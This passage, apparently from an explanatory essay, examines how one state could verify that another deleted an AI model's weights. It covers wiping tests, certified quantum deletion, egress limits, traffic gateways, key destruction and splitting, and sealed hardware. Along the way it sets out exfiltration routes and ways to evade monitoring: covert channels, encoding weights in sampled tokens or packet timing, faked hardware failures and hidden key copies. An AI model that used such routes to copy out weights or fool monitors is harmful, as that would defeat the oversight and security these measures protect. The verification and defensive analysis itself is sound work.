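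B might still have a covert channel, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line. Cankaya thinks that defenders can't realistically eliminate such channels but can hold them below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a 256-bit label takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, roughly 250 times the one-millisecond deadline. A can therefore accept imperfect isolation as long as it is sure that no fast link leads out, which inspectors have a reasonable chance of establishing.

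### What a pass establishes

If B passes, A can conclude that the tested machines, together with anything else that could answer in time, held nearly all of A's data while A was asking its questions. If A is also right about how much memory the machines had, and that they had no fast link to anywhere else, then the leftover space was no bigger than the memory the test couldn't reach plus the small share that the random questions could have missed. A can rule out a copy of the model on the machines at that moment only if this space was too small to hold one. B could pass whether or not the model had ever been on those machines, and could still have copies elsewhere from which to load it again the next day.

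## Can a state prove that it kept no other copy?

A wiping test can't rule out a copy somewhere else, such as on a memory card in a safe. B can't prove that no such copy exists by answering A's questions, however many A asks or however good they are.

### Why no conversation can settle it

B can keep a hidden copy of the weights and still answer A's questions exactly as it would if it had deleted every copy. An honest B works out each reply from its remaining files, A's messages and perhaps some random numbers. A cheating B that copied the weights to a memory card, locked the card in a safe and then deleted every other copy has all of those too. It can therefore work out the same replies, at the same speed, without using the card.

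Any test that honest B passes 99% of the time, cheating B can therefore pass 99% of the time as well. A pass changes A's beliefs only if one version of B is more likely to produce it than the other. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives:

*P(copy | pass) / P(no copy | pass) = P(copy) / P(no copy) × P(pass | copy) / P(pass | no copy)*

When B cheats in this way, the last fraction is 1. If A thought beforehand that there was a 60% chance of a hidden copy, it should still think so after a thousand rounds of questions. Zero-knowledge proofs and other cryptographic tools don't solve this problem. They let B show that it has something or has done some calculation, but B can always hide an ability by not using it.

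Cryptographers treat it as settled that someone who holds a file cannot prove they kept no other copy. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares an encrypted file to a locked safe. Returning the safe clearly gives up its contents, but someone who returns a file may have kept a copy that is just as good.

The argument makes three assumptions, and A could try to make any of them false:

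- **B has somewhere to keep the copy.** Proofs of secure erasure remove this assumption, but only where the prover's memory is bounded, as *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) notes. To apply one to a whole country, A would have to fill every drive, phone and memory card in it at the same time.
- **B could get the copy there.** If the weights could never have left one building, A doesn't need to search anywhere else.
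- **It is possible to copy the data.** This is true of ordinary files, but not of quantum states.

The argument also applies only to messages. If an inspector finds the card, or an informant tells A about it, A has evidence it would be much less likely to get if B were honest.

### Data that nobody can copy

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and can be a single particle of light. A sender can write a 0 or a 1 on it using either of two settings. Reading the qubit with the same setting gives the bit, but reading it with the other gives a random answer and destroys the original. A recipient who doesn't know the setting can't copy the qubit first and try both, because no one can copy an unknown quantum state.

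Broadbent and Islam used this to design an encryption scheme with certified deletion, in which the recipient of an encrypted message can prove that it has given up any chance of reading it. Suppose A sends B such a message:

1. A prepares a long row of qubits, each holding a random bit. It chooses setting 1 or setting 2 at random for each.
2. A hashes the bits that it wrote with setting 1, and scrambles the message with the result and a second random string. The bits that it wrote with setting 2 serve only as a check.
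3. A sends B the qubits and the scrambled message, but keeps the list of settings and the second string. These are the key.
4. To delete the message, B measures every qubit with setting 2 and sends A the results. This destroys the setting-1 bits, which B would have needed to unscramble the message.
5. A compares B's results with the check bits, and accepts the deletion if they match.

B can't leave the useful qubits out of the deletion, because it doesn't know which they are. If it measures 40 qubits with setting 1 to try to save part of the message, about 20 of them will be check qubits, and B has to guess what A wrote on each. Its chance of guessing all 20 correctly is about one in a million. Real devices make errors, so the actual scheme tolerates a few mismatches. B might still save a few bits, but the hash in step 2 makes them useless. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) had independently proposed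 a similar protocol in *Proving Erasure*, but found that attacks aimed at only a few bits could beat it.

The security proof uses an uncertainty relation for *n* qubits:

*H(X | what B has kept) + H(Z | B's certificate) ≥ n*

Here *X* is the string of bits that setting 1 would give, *Z* is the string that setting 2 would give, and *H* measures, in bits, how uncertain each string remains. (The full version uses two slightly different measures and allows a small chance of failure.) If B's certificate matches *Z* almost perfectly, the second term is close to zero, so B must know almost nothing about *X*. According to *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026), someone who passes has measured "almost" all the qubits with the check setting. Even if A then publishes the key, B can't read the message, however powerful its computers are.

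Later research has made the idea more practical. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends it to public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, and to versions in which the two sides exchange only ordinary, non-quantum messages. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) describes a test that lets a quantum server prove that nobody has stolen usable information about a customer's data. The test leaves the data intact and can be repeated as often as the customer likes.

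None of this helps with B's model, because B trained it on ordinary chips and stored it as ordinary bits. B could write the weights onto qubits now and produce a perfect deletion certificate for them, but it might still have the original file. The scheme in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) has a small version of this problem. When the sender has only an ordinary computer, its messages determine the quantum state that the server prepares, and nobody can prove that those messages were deleted. The scheme therefore probably can't protect data against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

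Broadbent and Islam's scheme fails if the recipient gets the key before producing the deletion certificate, because the recipient can then read the message without disturbing the qubits. B is in a similar position, since it has been able to read its own weights from the start. A custodian that stores another party's encrypted data and has never opened it might one day use certified deletion. B could use it only if its weights had been in quantum form throughout training, and a terabyte is eight trillion bits, far more than any quantum memory can hold.

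### Showing that no copy could have left

B could instead try to show that the weights have never been able to leave one building. If A accepts that, a wiping test on that building covers every copy. According to *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, weights can leave a data centre only physically, for example on a hard drive, or through its internet connection.

The internet connection is easier to control than it sounds, because weights are such large files. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggested using this in 2024, by limiting egress, which is the data leaving a facility or machine. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have taken more than 10 gigabytes through its cables, whatever method they used, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. A file of *S* bytes takes 8*S*/*r* seconds to leave at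 *r* bits a second, so a one-terabyte model takes:

| Outgoing rate | Time to move one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second | 20 seconds |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days |
| 1 kilobit a second | 250 years |

Compressing the weights shortens all of these times, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns. If B could shrink the file to a quarter of its size, 28 hours would become seven, and 250 years would become about 63. To keep a terabyte of uncompressed weights from leaving for ten years, A would have to hold egress below about 25 kilobits a second.

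Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used egress limits (limits on outbound data traffic) since May 2025. They are supposed to help the company detect the unusual traffic caused by an attempt to move the weights, in time to block it. Anthropic calls the limits preliminary, and its security measures are aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers.

It is hard to set a low limit at a site that serves customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A limit high enough for a day's answers would therefore let the model out in a day. Since text compresses much better than weights, a developer could compress the answers and set a lower limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models could send out only very short answers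 to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for the customer. A site used only for training has no customers, so A could demand a very low limit there.

### Taps and gateways

Where B does serve customers, A needs to check what the traffic contains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a secure gateway for this. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world runs through the gateway, where network taps copy and hash the traffic. A receives only the hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives B a copy of everything that goes to A, so B can check that A's equipment isn't sending out secrets.

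B stores the traffic itself and has to produce any part that A picks for a replay, as it does with its training records. The taps wouldn't stop B from sending out the weights, but if it did, it would have a terabyte of hashed traffic that it couldn't explain.

B could try to hide the weights inside traffic that looks normal. Each packet has fields that the sender can fill in freely, and the sender can also encode a message in the gaps between packets. The gateway overwrites the free fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides help generate the random numbers, each committing to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can use them to encode a message.

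The model's answers are the hardest place to police. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so B could rig the choices to encode the weights a little at a time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes fixing the random numbers in advance, so that a trusted computer can rerun the same question and should get nearly the same answer. Rounding differences between chips still leave B a little freedom. In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

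Cankaya and colleagues start from the same result but conclude that the model could be leaked in under three days, a much shorter time, because they assume far more traffic. With a remaining leak of about 0.1 bits per token, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 megabits a second. This is a worst case, with every chip fully busy and B in control of every answer, but it means A can't rely on a percentage without knowing how much text the site produces.

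The leak would almost disappear if B's chips gave exactly repeatable results, and Cankaya and colleagues cite software from DeepSeek that is meant to achieve this with little loss of speed. The other channels they examined could carry much less data. For example, B could send out about one kilobit a day by faking hardware failures at the normal rate.

This defence has a gap that matters more between states than between a company and a thief. Rerunning a computation shows that its output is correct, but B writes the programs and could write one whose correct output contains the weights. Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. A would therefore have to check what B's programs do as well as whether B ran them faithfully.

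Nobody has built the full gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that two companies, Amodo Design and Ulyssean, have already built prototypes of simpler taps.

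### People and drives

A gateway cannot stop someone from taking data out on a memory card in their pocket. A person who carries a one-terabyte card past the guards in a minute moves data at 133 gigabits a second.

Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to others and assume someone is guarding the building. Cankaya's separate draft of a whole verification system describes what the guarding would involve. Monitors would continuously watch the outer perimeter, the cabling of the taps, everyone who enters or leaves, and every device those people touch. Sensors would detect suspicious radio and sound signals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the staff could live on site with little outside contact, which needs political will more than new technology.

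The most detailed rules are in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for developers who expect attacks from the most capable states. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The weights must stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth, and any larger transfer must go by encrypted drive. Only people with the highest clearance may enter without an escort, and they must work in pairs. The group wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and warns that developers can't add the necessary buildings and hardware at short notice.

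However, the standard is meant to help B keep outsiders out, whereas A needs to stop B's own people from taking the weights. Under these rules, B's security chief approves the building, B's managers vet the staff, and B has the keys to the encrypted drives, so B could smuggle out a copy without breaking any of its own procedures. A would need its own guards at the doors, a veto over every drive that leaves, and a requirement that B destroy broken drives inside the building. B would then worry that A's guards might steal the weights. Cankaya answers that B could require inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds, who would watch each other.

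### When the watching has to start

All of this works only if monitoring began before any weights were worth copying. A needs a limit on all the data that has left the building since the first useful checkpoint, and a fast link can carry out a terabyte in 20 unmonitored seconds.

That rules out B's secret run. If B finished a month before A arrived, even a 10-megabyte-a-second connection could have sent out 26 copies in that time. B's network logs can't prove otherwise, because B could have edited them, and taps that A installs now can't recover last month's traffic.

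The approach is more useful for a model that B trained openly, under monitoring, and that an agreement later forbids. This could easily happen. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). States could likewise tighten a limit on training after some of them had already trained models that exceed the new limit. If such a model had always been kept inside a sealed site, B could wipe the site and A would have good reason to believe that no copy was left.

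### Copies that leave for ordinary reasons

Even a developer with nothing to hide would have to change how it works, because normal practice spreads copies around.

Limits on outgoing data are hardest to apply when a model is trained across several sites. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each step of ordinary training requires a machine to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes of updates, and that a step takes roughly ten seconds. Any limit strict enough to stop the weights from being copied out would also block these updates.

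Some training methods need much less communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one called DiLoCo, in which each machine trains alone for 500 steps before it shares its updates. On a model with 8 billion weights, this reduced the traffic between two machines from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which is still enough for six copies of the model at two bytes per weight. Since the sites together have everything needed to continue training, A would have to guard all of them and the cables that connect them. Encrypting the traffic protects it from thieves, but B has the keys and could record its own traffic. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their one-building rule may make multi-site training infeasible. Their only alternative, which they call speculative, is to carry updates between sites on drives once a day.

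Backups are a simpler problem but just as serious. A sensible developer keeps a spare copy in another building in case of fire. Rinberg and colleagues list stolen backups among the ways an attacker could get the weights. B would have to do without off-site backups or build a second sealed site for them.

A thief might also have taken a copy without B knowing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. The report describes only access to the model, which is much less serious than copying its weights. But someone who did steal the weights could run the model without any of the developer's controls. B could then honestly say that it had no copy left while the model was still in use elsewhere. If a copy turned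 up after the deletion, a dishonest B could also blame thieves, and A might have no way to tell whether that was true.

Deleting weights is pointless once the developer has published them, and Khawam's article notes that developers lose control at that moment. If Moonshot deleted all its copies of Kimi K3, the model would remain on the drives of everyone who has downloaded it since July, and Moonshot could get it back from any of them. B says that it never published its model, but it could have uploaded the weights under a false name before A arrived. That would be strange if B wanted to keep its lead, since A could download them too. It makes more sense if B mainly wants to ensure that nobody can take the model away.

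## Does destroying the encryption key destroy the model?

B can't prove that it has no hidden copy of its weights, but it may be able to make every copy useless. If B has only ever stored the weights in encrypted form, and nobody has the key any more, A doesn't need to find the copies.

### Why 32 bytes are enough

Encryption combines a file with numbers that look random, and only someone with the key can produce those numbers again. The toy model's weights are 12, 53, 88 and 7. If the key generates 47, 81, 30 and 66, B adds each number to the matching weight, keeps the last two digits, and stores 59, 34, 18 and 73. Anyone with the key can regenerate the numbers and subtract them. Someone without the key can't tell which number from 0 to 99 the first weight was, because for each possibility some number would turn it into 59.

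A real cipher such as AES-256 can encrypt a very long file with one key of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The key to a one-terabyte model is about 31 billion times smaller than the model. B could in principle try every possible key, but there are about 10^77 of them. A billion computers, each trying a billion billion keys a second for a century, would have roughly one chance in 10^40 of finding the right one.

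Destroying an encryption key typically takes a fraction of a second, according to the July 2025 draft of Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the US government's advice on erasing data. By comparison, Amodo Design's engineers needed an hour and 35 minutes to overwrite a one-terabyte drive. Overwriting also misses a drive's spare flash memory, which is 124 of 1,024 gigabytes in the draft's example. If the drive encrypts everything it stores, destroying the key makes any scraps of the model in that spare memory unreadable too.

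An encrypted drive holds the same random-looking data before and after the key is destroyed, so A cannot tell from examining the drive whether a key still exists somewhere.

### An idea from backup tapes

The method comes from Boneh and Lipton (1996), in *A Revocable Backup System*, which describes a way to delete a file from old backup tapes. Fetching and erasing every tape would be slow, since tapes may be stored off-site or in a cellar, and the operator might miss one. In their system, the computer encrypts each file with its own random key before writing it to tape. It can then delete the file from every tape by erasing the key, without anyone handling the tapes.

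The keys need a backup too, or one disk crash would make the whole archive unreadable. Boneh and Lipton put all the keys in one file and encrypt it with a new master key at every backup. The master key is never written to the tape. They suggest, as one option, that the operator write it on paper and destroy the paper with the previous key, in which case the security of the whole archive depends on that paper.

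Tim May objected within months on the Cypherpunks mailing list, in the thread *Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers* (1996). He wrote that because "keys = data", the scheme only moves the problem from one set of data to another, and that many internet providers would probably keep backups of the keys.

May's objection is even stronger when the owner is the adversary. Smallness makes a key easy to destroy, but it also makes it easy to hide. B could write 256 bits on a slip of paper as 64 characters. A limit on outgoing traffic wouldn't help much either, because even at one kilobit a second a key gets out in a quarter of a second. (B would still need a copy of the encrypted weights to use it on.)

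### What the standard requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this method cryptographic erase. Its current guidelines, SP 800-88 Revision 2, came out in September 2025 and replaced a 2014 version. According to a summary by BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, the revision requires a cipher with at least 128 bits of security and allows the method only if the owner has encrypted all the sensitive data on the device. The owner must also erase every related key, including keys that encrypt other keys, and document the operation in detail.

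The July draft rules out cryptographic erase if the owner stored sensitive data on the device and then turned on encryption without wiping the device first, or doesn't know whether this happened. It also says not to trust the method if the device's keys are backed up elsewhere, unless the organisation is highly confident about where and how it stored them. NIST's announcement of the final version says the new text clarifies when keys managed outside the device are potentially acceptable.

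These rules are for an owner who wants the data gone, worries about who will get the drive next, and has no reason to lie about its own backups. The draft's main check after a purely electronic erase is whether the tool finished without errors, and B could fake that. In *The Storage Security Shake-Up*, a January 2026 webinar, Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard still listed what counts as "proof" of sanitisation as an open question. A can use the standard's conditions as a checklist, but it needs evidence for each condition from a source other than B.

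### Were the weights ever readable?

Destroying the key does not affect an unencrypted copy, so A has to know that B never stored one. An organisation can encrypt a medical record or a bank statement when it arrives. Model weights are harder to protect because B creates them, on ordinary chips that work with unencrypted numbers, and B's software could save those numbers to an unencrypted drive at any point. To rule this out, A would need training to run from the start on chips that hide the decrypted weights from the chips' owner.

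If B encrypts each checkpoint, compressed version and fine-tuned descendant with its own key, destroying the key to the final model leaves the others readable to anyone with their keys. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports the same problem in AI agents that keep notes about their users. When a user asked an agent to forget a message containing a secret, summaries the agent had written from that message often still contained the secret. In a test where each note had its own key, an attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered 67 of 71 such secrets.

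They solve this by computing each note's key partly from the keys of whatever the agent was reading when it wrote the note. Destroying one key then makes all the descendants unreadable, even those that nobody can locate, and the attacker recovered none of the 71. B could encrypt its models in the same way, so that decrypting a compressed version requires the original's key as well as its own. That would solve part of the inventory problem, in which B leaves relatives of the model off its list. But it only works if B makes every descendant inside the system, and Ameur and colleagues note that no such scheme affects data that someone has already copied out.

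### Who has seen the key?

If B generates the key on an ordinary computer, it can read the key and write it down. Organisations avoid this with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates keys and uses them internally. The draft guidelines also cover how random the device's numbers are. This matters if B supplied the device, because B could have rigged it to choose among only 2^40 starting values. The keys would look random to A, but B could try every starting value in under 20 minutes at a billion per second.

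Microsoft, Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm have developed an open design called L.O.C.K. to better protect the keys in drives that encrypt their contents. According to the specification from the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, the drive's firmware never has access to the key that encrypts the data, and no decrypted copy of that key remains in the drive when the power is off. The aim is to make cloud companies confident enough in key deletion to reuse old drives instead of destroying them. A could read the published design, but it would still have to check that B's chips match it.

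Backup copies of the key are the worst problem. A careful operator makes several, because losing the key means losing the data. Radia Perlman, a network engineer who worked on disappearing data at Sun Microsystems, writes in *File System Design with Assured Delete* that it is difficult to keep keys robustly for a time and then reliably destroy every copy. She proposed giving both tasks to a specialised third party called an ephemerizer.

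If B has ever held the key, B cannot prove to A that the key has been destroyed, because B could have kept a hidden copy, just as it could with the weights.

### How long must the cipher last?

Deleting the key doesn't delete the encrypted weights. If B still has a copy, B can keep it and wait for someone to break the cipher. Boneh and Lipton recognized this risk in 1996 and recommended unusually long keys for tapes that would be stored for years. BitRaser's summary of the IEEE 2883.1 standard warns that quantum computers in particular could weaken older ciphers.

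The known threat to AES-256 is modest. The best general quantum attack would reduce the search from 2^256 steps to about 2^128. At a trillion steps a second, that would still take about 10^19 years. A 128-bit key meets the NIST minimum, but the same attack would need only about 2^64 steps to break it, or seven months at that speed. Nobody is close to building such a machine, but A has no reason to accept the shorter key.

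B should also avoid encrypting too much data with one key. Chandramouli and colleagues report that the 2025 standard for the cipher mode in most self-encrypting drives recommends at most one tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) per key and forbids more than 256 tebibytes. A one-terabyte model just fits within the recommended limit, but the hundred training checkpoints that take up 81 terabytes would need at least 74 keys to stay within it.

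How long the weights need to stay secret depends partly on the agreement. A model that alarms A today may be ordinary in five years if AI progress continues, but B's encrypted file could remain valuable for decades if the agreement works and nobody trains anything better. A mathematical breakthrough against AES seems unlikely, but nobody can rule it out, so A should still have inspectors wipe or destroy whatever encrypted copies they can find.

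### Splitting the key

B's main problem is that A can't trust what B says about its own copies of the key. They could avoid this by making sure B never has the whole key.

Cryptographers can split a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them restore it and fewer reveal nothing. For *k* = 2, the secret can be the height at which a straight line starts. Suppose the secret is 42 and the line rises by a randomly chosen 17 at each step. The shares are the heights after one, two and three steps: 59, 76 and 93. Anyone with two shares can work out the slope and trace the line back to 42. Someone with only the 59 learns nothing, because a line from any starting height could pass through it. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime, so that every secret is exactly as likely as any other. For *k* = 3, the line becomes a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

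If the holders destroy *d* shares, *n* − *d* remain, and the secret is lost once fewer than *k* are left:

*n* − *d* < *k*, or equivalently *d* ≥ *n* − *k* + 1

Boneh and Lipton proposed such a split for their master key, so that a few dishonest or broken key servers would do no harm.

Suppose A, B and three neutral states each hold one share of a 3-of-5 key. The formula gives 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, so destroying three shares is enough. If A and two of the neutral states destroy theirs, B and the remaining neutral state cannot restore the key even by combining their two shares. If only two shares were destroyed, the other three holders could still restore it.

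But shares can be copied like any other data, and A can be certain only about its own. If there is an independent 10% chance that each of the two neutral states secretly kept a copy and will give it to B, then B has a 19% chance of getting the third share it needs. A 3-of-5 split still works after any two shares are lost. This suits shares that a custodian holds for later return, but it works against A when the goal is permanent deletion.

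### Two rivals, two shares

In a 2-of-2 split, A has one share and B has the other. Here *n* − *k* + 1 is 1, so destroying either share destroys the key. Each side picks a random 256-bit number as its share, and the key is the two numbers combined bit by bit. For any number B holds, each of the roughly 10^77 possible keys matches exactly one number that A might have picked, so once A's number is gone, B can't learn anything about the key from its own.

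The arrangement would run like this:

1. Before training starts, A and B each generate a share on their own equipment.
2. Each sends its share, encrypted, to protected hardware inside the training machines, which combines them and never reveals the result.
3. That hardware encrypts every checkpoint and every other copy of the weights before it leaves the chips.
4. To delete the model, A destroys its share, and inspectors watch B cut the power so that the machines lose the combined key.

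Once A has destroyed its share of the key, B can't use the encrypted weights, however many copies it has of them or of its own share. A doesn't have to search the country or trust what B says about the copies, because the deletion happened in A's own office. The argument that no conversation can rule out a hidden copy doesn't apply, since B never had A's share to copy. None of the other deletion methods gives A this much assurance. By destroying its own share, B gets a similar assurance against A, which might have kept the other share and stolen the encrypted file.

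The storage industry is moving towards something similar. In April 2026 the Trusted Computing Group, which writes security standards for computer hardware, published a specification for multiparty authorisation of a drive's encryption key. Chandramouli and colleagues say the specification lets keys from outside the drive control access and sanitisation. This would protect a file on a locked drive, but once the parties unlock the drive, the attached server can read the file.

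The scheme fails if B ever had the whole key. Suppose B generates a key, encrypts its weights, splits the key and gives A a share. To A, this looks the same as a scheme in which B never had the whole key, but B may have copied the key before splitting it, and then destroying A's share would achieve nothing. The scheme also fails if B could ever read the weights, since B could have kept an unencrypted copy. Both problems rule it out for B's secret run, because B trained that model alone on its own machines.

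Even when A and B have set everything up in advance, their two shares must be combined inside protected hardware before anyone can train or run the model. That hardware then holds the whole key and the readable weights, perhaps for months. If B can break into it once during that time, B no longer needs A's share to use the model.

### What a key ceremony can show

A and B would have to generate, load and eventually destroy the shares in front of witnesses. Organisations with important keys already hold witnessed events called key ceremonies. The best-known are for the root of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. All the signed records below the root depend on one key for their authenticity, so someone who stole it could forge them. IANA, the body that coordinates internet names and numbers, keeps the key in hardware security modules at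 two guarded sites, in California and Virginia.

IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live and admits a few observers in person, according to its notice for *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025). At *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, on 12 August 2026, staff had a four-hour slot to sign the next quarter's keys and destroy two old modules. IANA published the script in advance. Afterwards it added an annotated copy, footage from three audit cameras, logs from the signing computer and a security module, and a certificate that the old modules' critical components had been destroyed. It also released the signing computer's operating system with its hash, so that anyone can examine the software.

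Small departures from the script, called exceptions, are normal. A participant writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, described one ceremony as the first in two years with no exceptions. Rivals would need to agree in advance on which exceptions are harmless. Otherwise, either side could use a dropped card or a rebooted laptop as grounds for rejecting the result.

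An outsider can learn from such a record that the staff followed the published steps and that particular devices no longer exist. That is useful evidence against carelessness, and a lone dishonest employee would have trouble cheating on camera. It is much weaker evidence against an operator that wants to deceive. The footage can't show whether a module exported a copy of its key a year earlier, or whether the manufacturer rigged its random numbers. Destroying a device also needn't destroy the key. The published files from IANA's own ceremony include a log from another module, 7W, and IANA can go on signing without the two modules it destroyed.

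A can generate and destroy its own share at home, so it would need a ceremony only for the hardware that combines the shares. A could, for example, have B supply ten identical units, choose one at random to use, and take the other nine apart. If B had tampered with one unit, A would have a 90% chance of opening it. If B had tampered with more, A would be certain to open at least one of them. In either case, A might still fail to recognise a well-hidden change. The ceremony would also cover only a few hours at the start and end of the model's life, and for the months in between, A would depend on the chips to keep the weights from B.

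## Can weights be tied to hardware so that they cannot be copied out?

When A and B each hold half of a key, A still has to trust the protected hardware, owned by B, that joins the halves and works with the readable weights. If that hardware does keep the weights from B, A gains a great deal, because the model then works only inside particular devices, which A can count.

Suppose the two states have tied a model to 3,200 chips in 400 servers. B may have copies of the encrypted file all over the country, but they are useless without one of those chips. To verify deletion, inspectors therefore don't have to search for every copy. They check off 3,200 serial numbers, much as they would count missiles, and watch B crush the chips or erase the keys inside them.

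But the count has to be complete, so A would need to see the remains of every chip that B says broke. If B says that 0.25% of the chips broke and were thrown away, that is eight chips, enough to run Mistral Large 3.

Disabling a chip also protects the model less well than destroying it. Nvidia sold a card, the CMP 170HX, with much of its capability switched off. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) describes how owners restored its full computing speed and all 64 gigabytes of its usable memory. If B disables chips, A should make sure B also erases the keys, so that a restored chip can't read the model.

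### Chips that identify themselves

The most widely available protection is the trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that keeps data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the machine's owner. Cloud companies offer it to customers who don't want the cloud's staff to read their data. The chip can also give evidence of which program it is running, which engineers call attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a developer could protect weights this way:

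1. The developer encrypts the weights and leaves the key with a key server.
2. A chip that wants to run the model hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key built into the hardware.
3. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
4. If both are right, the server sends the key in a form that only the protected environment can read.
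5. The chip decrypts the weights inside that environment and runs the model.

In some versions, the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the AI chip, so they are briefly readable in both. In others, only the AI chip gets the key.

Either way, the weights end up readable in the AI chip's memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that Nvidia's protection encrypts data travelling between chips but not the memory that holds the weights, which it protects only by controlling access. The chip reads the weights again for every token it produces, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. Someone who can probe the hardware or bypass its firmware could therefore recover them. Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the memory so that a raw copy is jumbled. They aim only to make theft harder, and their method doesn't stop an attacker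 who controls the server's operating system, as B would.

The weights also exist before step 1. Pattern Labs and Anthropic deal only with running a model, and warn that insecure backups could defeat the arrangement. For dangerous models, they suggest that a developer might seal the weights from the start of training so that even the developer can't read them, which is what A needs. But current efforts focus primarily on running models, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by authors from the security company Irregular, RAND and elsewhere. It lists secure training among the projects still to do.

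### Keys from a chip's flaws

If the maker writes the secret key into each chip, it could keep a list of the keys. A chip can avoid this risk by deriving a key from its own physical irregularities. When a memory cell gets power, it settles at 0 or 1, and tiny differences between its transistors usually determine which. The pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip, but one chip produces nearly the same pattern every time. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function.

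The key must be exactly the same each time, because a key with one wrong bit decrypts nothing. The chip can correct errors by spreading each bit of the key over several cells and taking a majority vote. If each cell has a 10% chance of starting up with the wrong value, a vote among 15 cells is wrong about once in 30,000 times, and a 256-bit key comes out right more than 99% of the time.

The key exists only while the chip is on, so B can't extract it from a chip that is off, and crushing the chip destroys the key permanently. This protects the key better than it protects the weights, which are still decrypted in memory while the model runs. A also needs evidence that the key came from a real chip and not from a program on B's laptop. In practice that probably means a signature from the chip's maker, which would make the scheme depend on the maker again.

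A different approach is a hardware-locked network, in which the developer trains the weights to give correct answers only on a device with the right key. Anyone can read these weights, but they shouldn't work on other devices. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that other researchers recovered key information from a locked network without reading the key from the device. They needed the locked weights, the network's design and the ability to query the model and see its output scores. B would have all of these, so A shouldn't rely on locking alone.

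### FlexHEG: weights that leave only in code

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a device that would cover training as well. The design, flexHEG for short, puts an AI chip, all its memory and a small security processor into one sealed enclosure. Everything going in or out passes through the security processor, which can block or encrypt it. One possible rule is that weights may leave only in a form that other approved devices can decrypt.

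Suppose B trains a model on such devices. The weights start as random numbers inside the enclosures. The devices encrypt updates before exchanging them and checkpoints before saving them. When training ends, B loads the encrypted weights onto approved devices and runs the model. During training and use, the weights are unencrypted only in the chips' memory inside the enclosures, so B never has a readable file to copy.

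If someone tries to open an enclosure, sensors make the device wipe its secrets and blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip, permanently disabling it. A false alarm would cost B an expensive chip.

The owner can't change the rules alone, because the device accepts new firmware only if enough members of a fixed group have signed it. A and B would each want a veto. Otherwise, B and its allies could approve an update that lets the weights out, or A and its allies could approve one that sends the weights to A.

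The devices could also stop working unless they receive a fresh update every three months or so. To delete a model, the group could sign an update that erases the model's keys, and any device that B had hidden from the inspectors would stop working when its last update expired. However, Petrie and colleagues would let owners permanently return their devices to a minimal set of rules, so that nobody can use updates to impose ever tighter ones. Returning to those rules would also have to erase the model's keys, or B could do so and keep the model.

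### A sealed box that only answers questions

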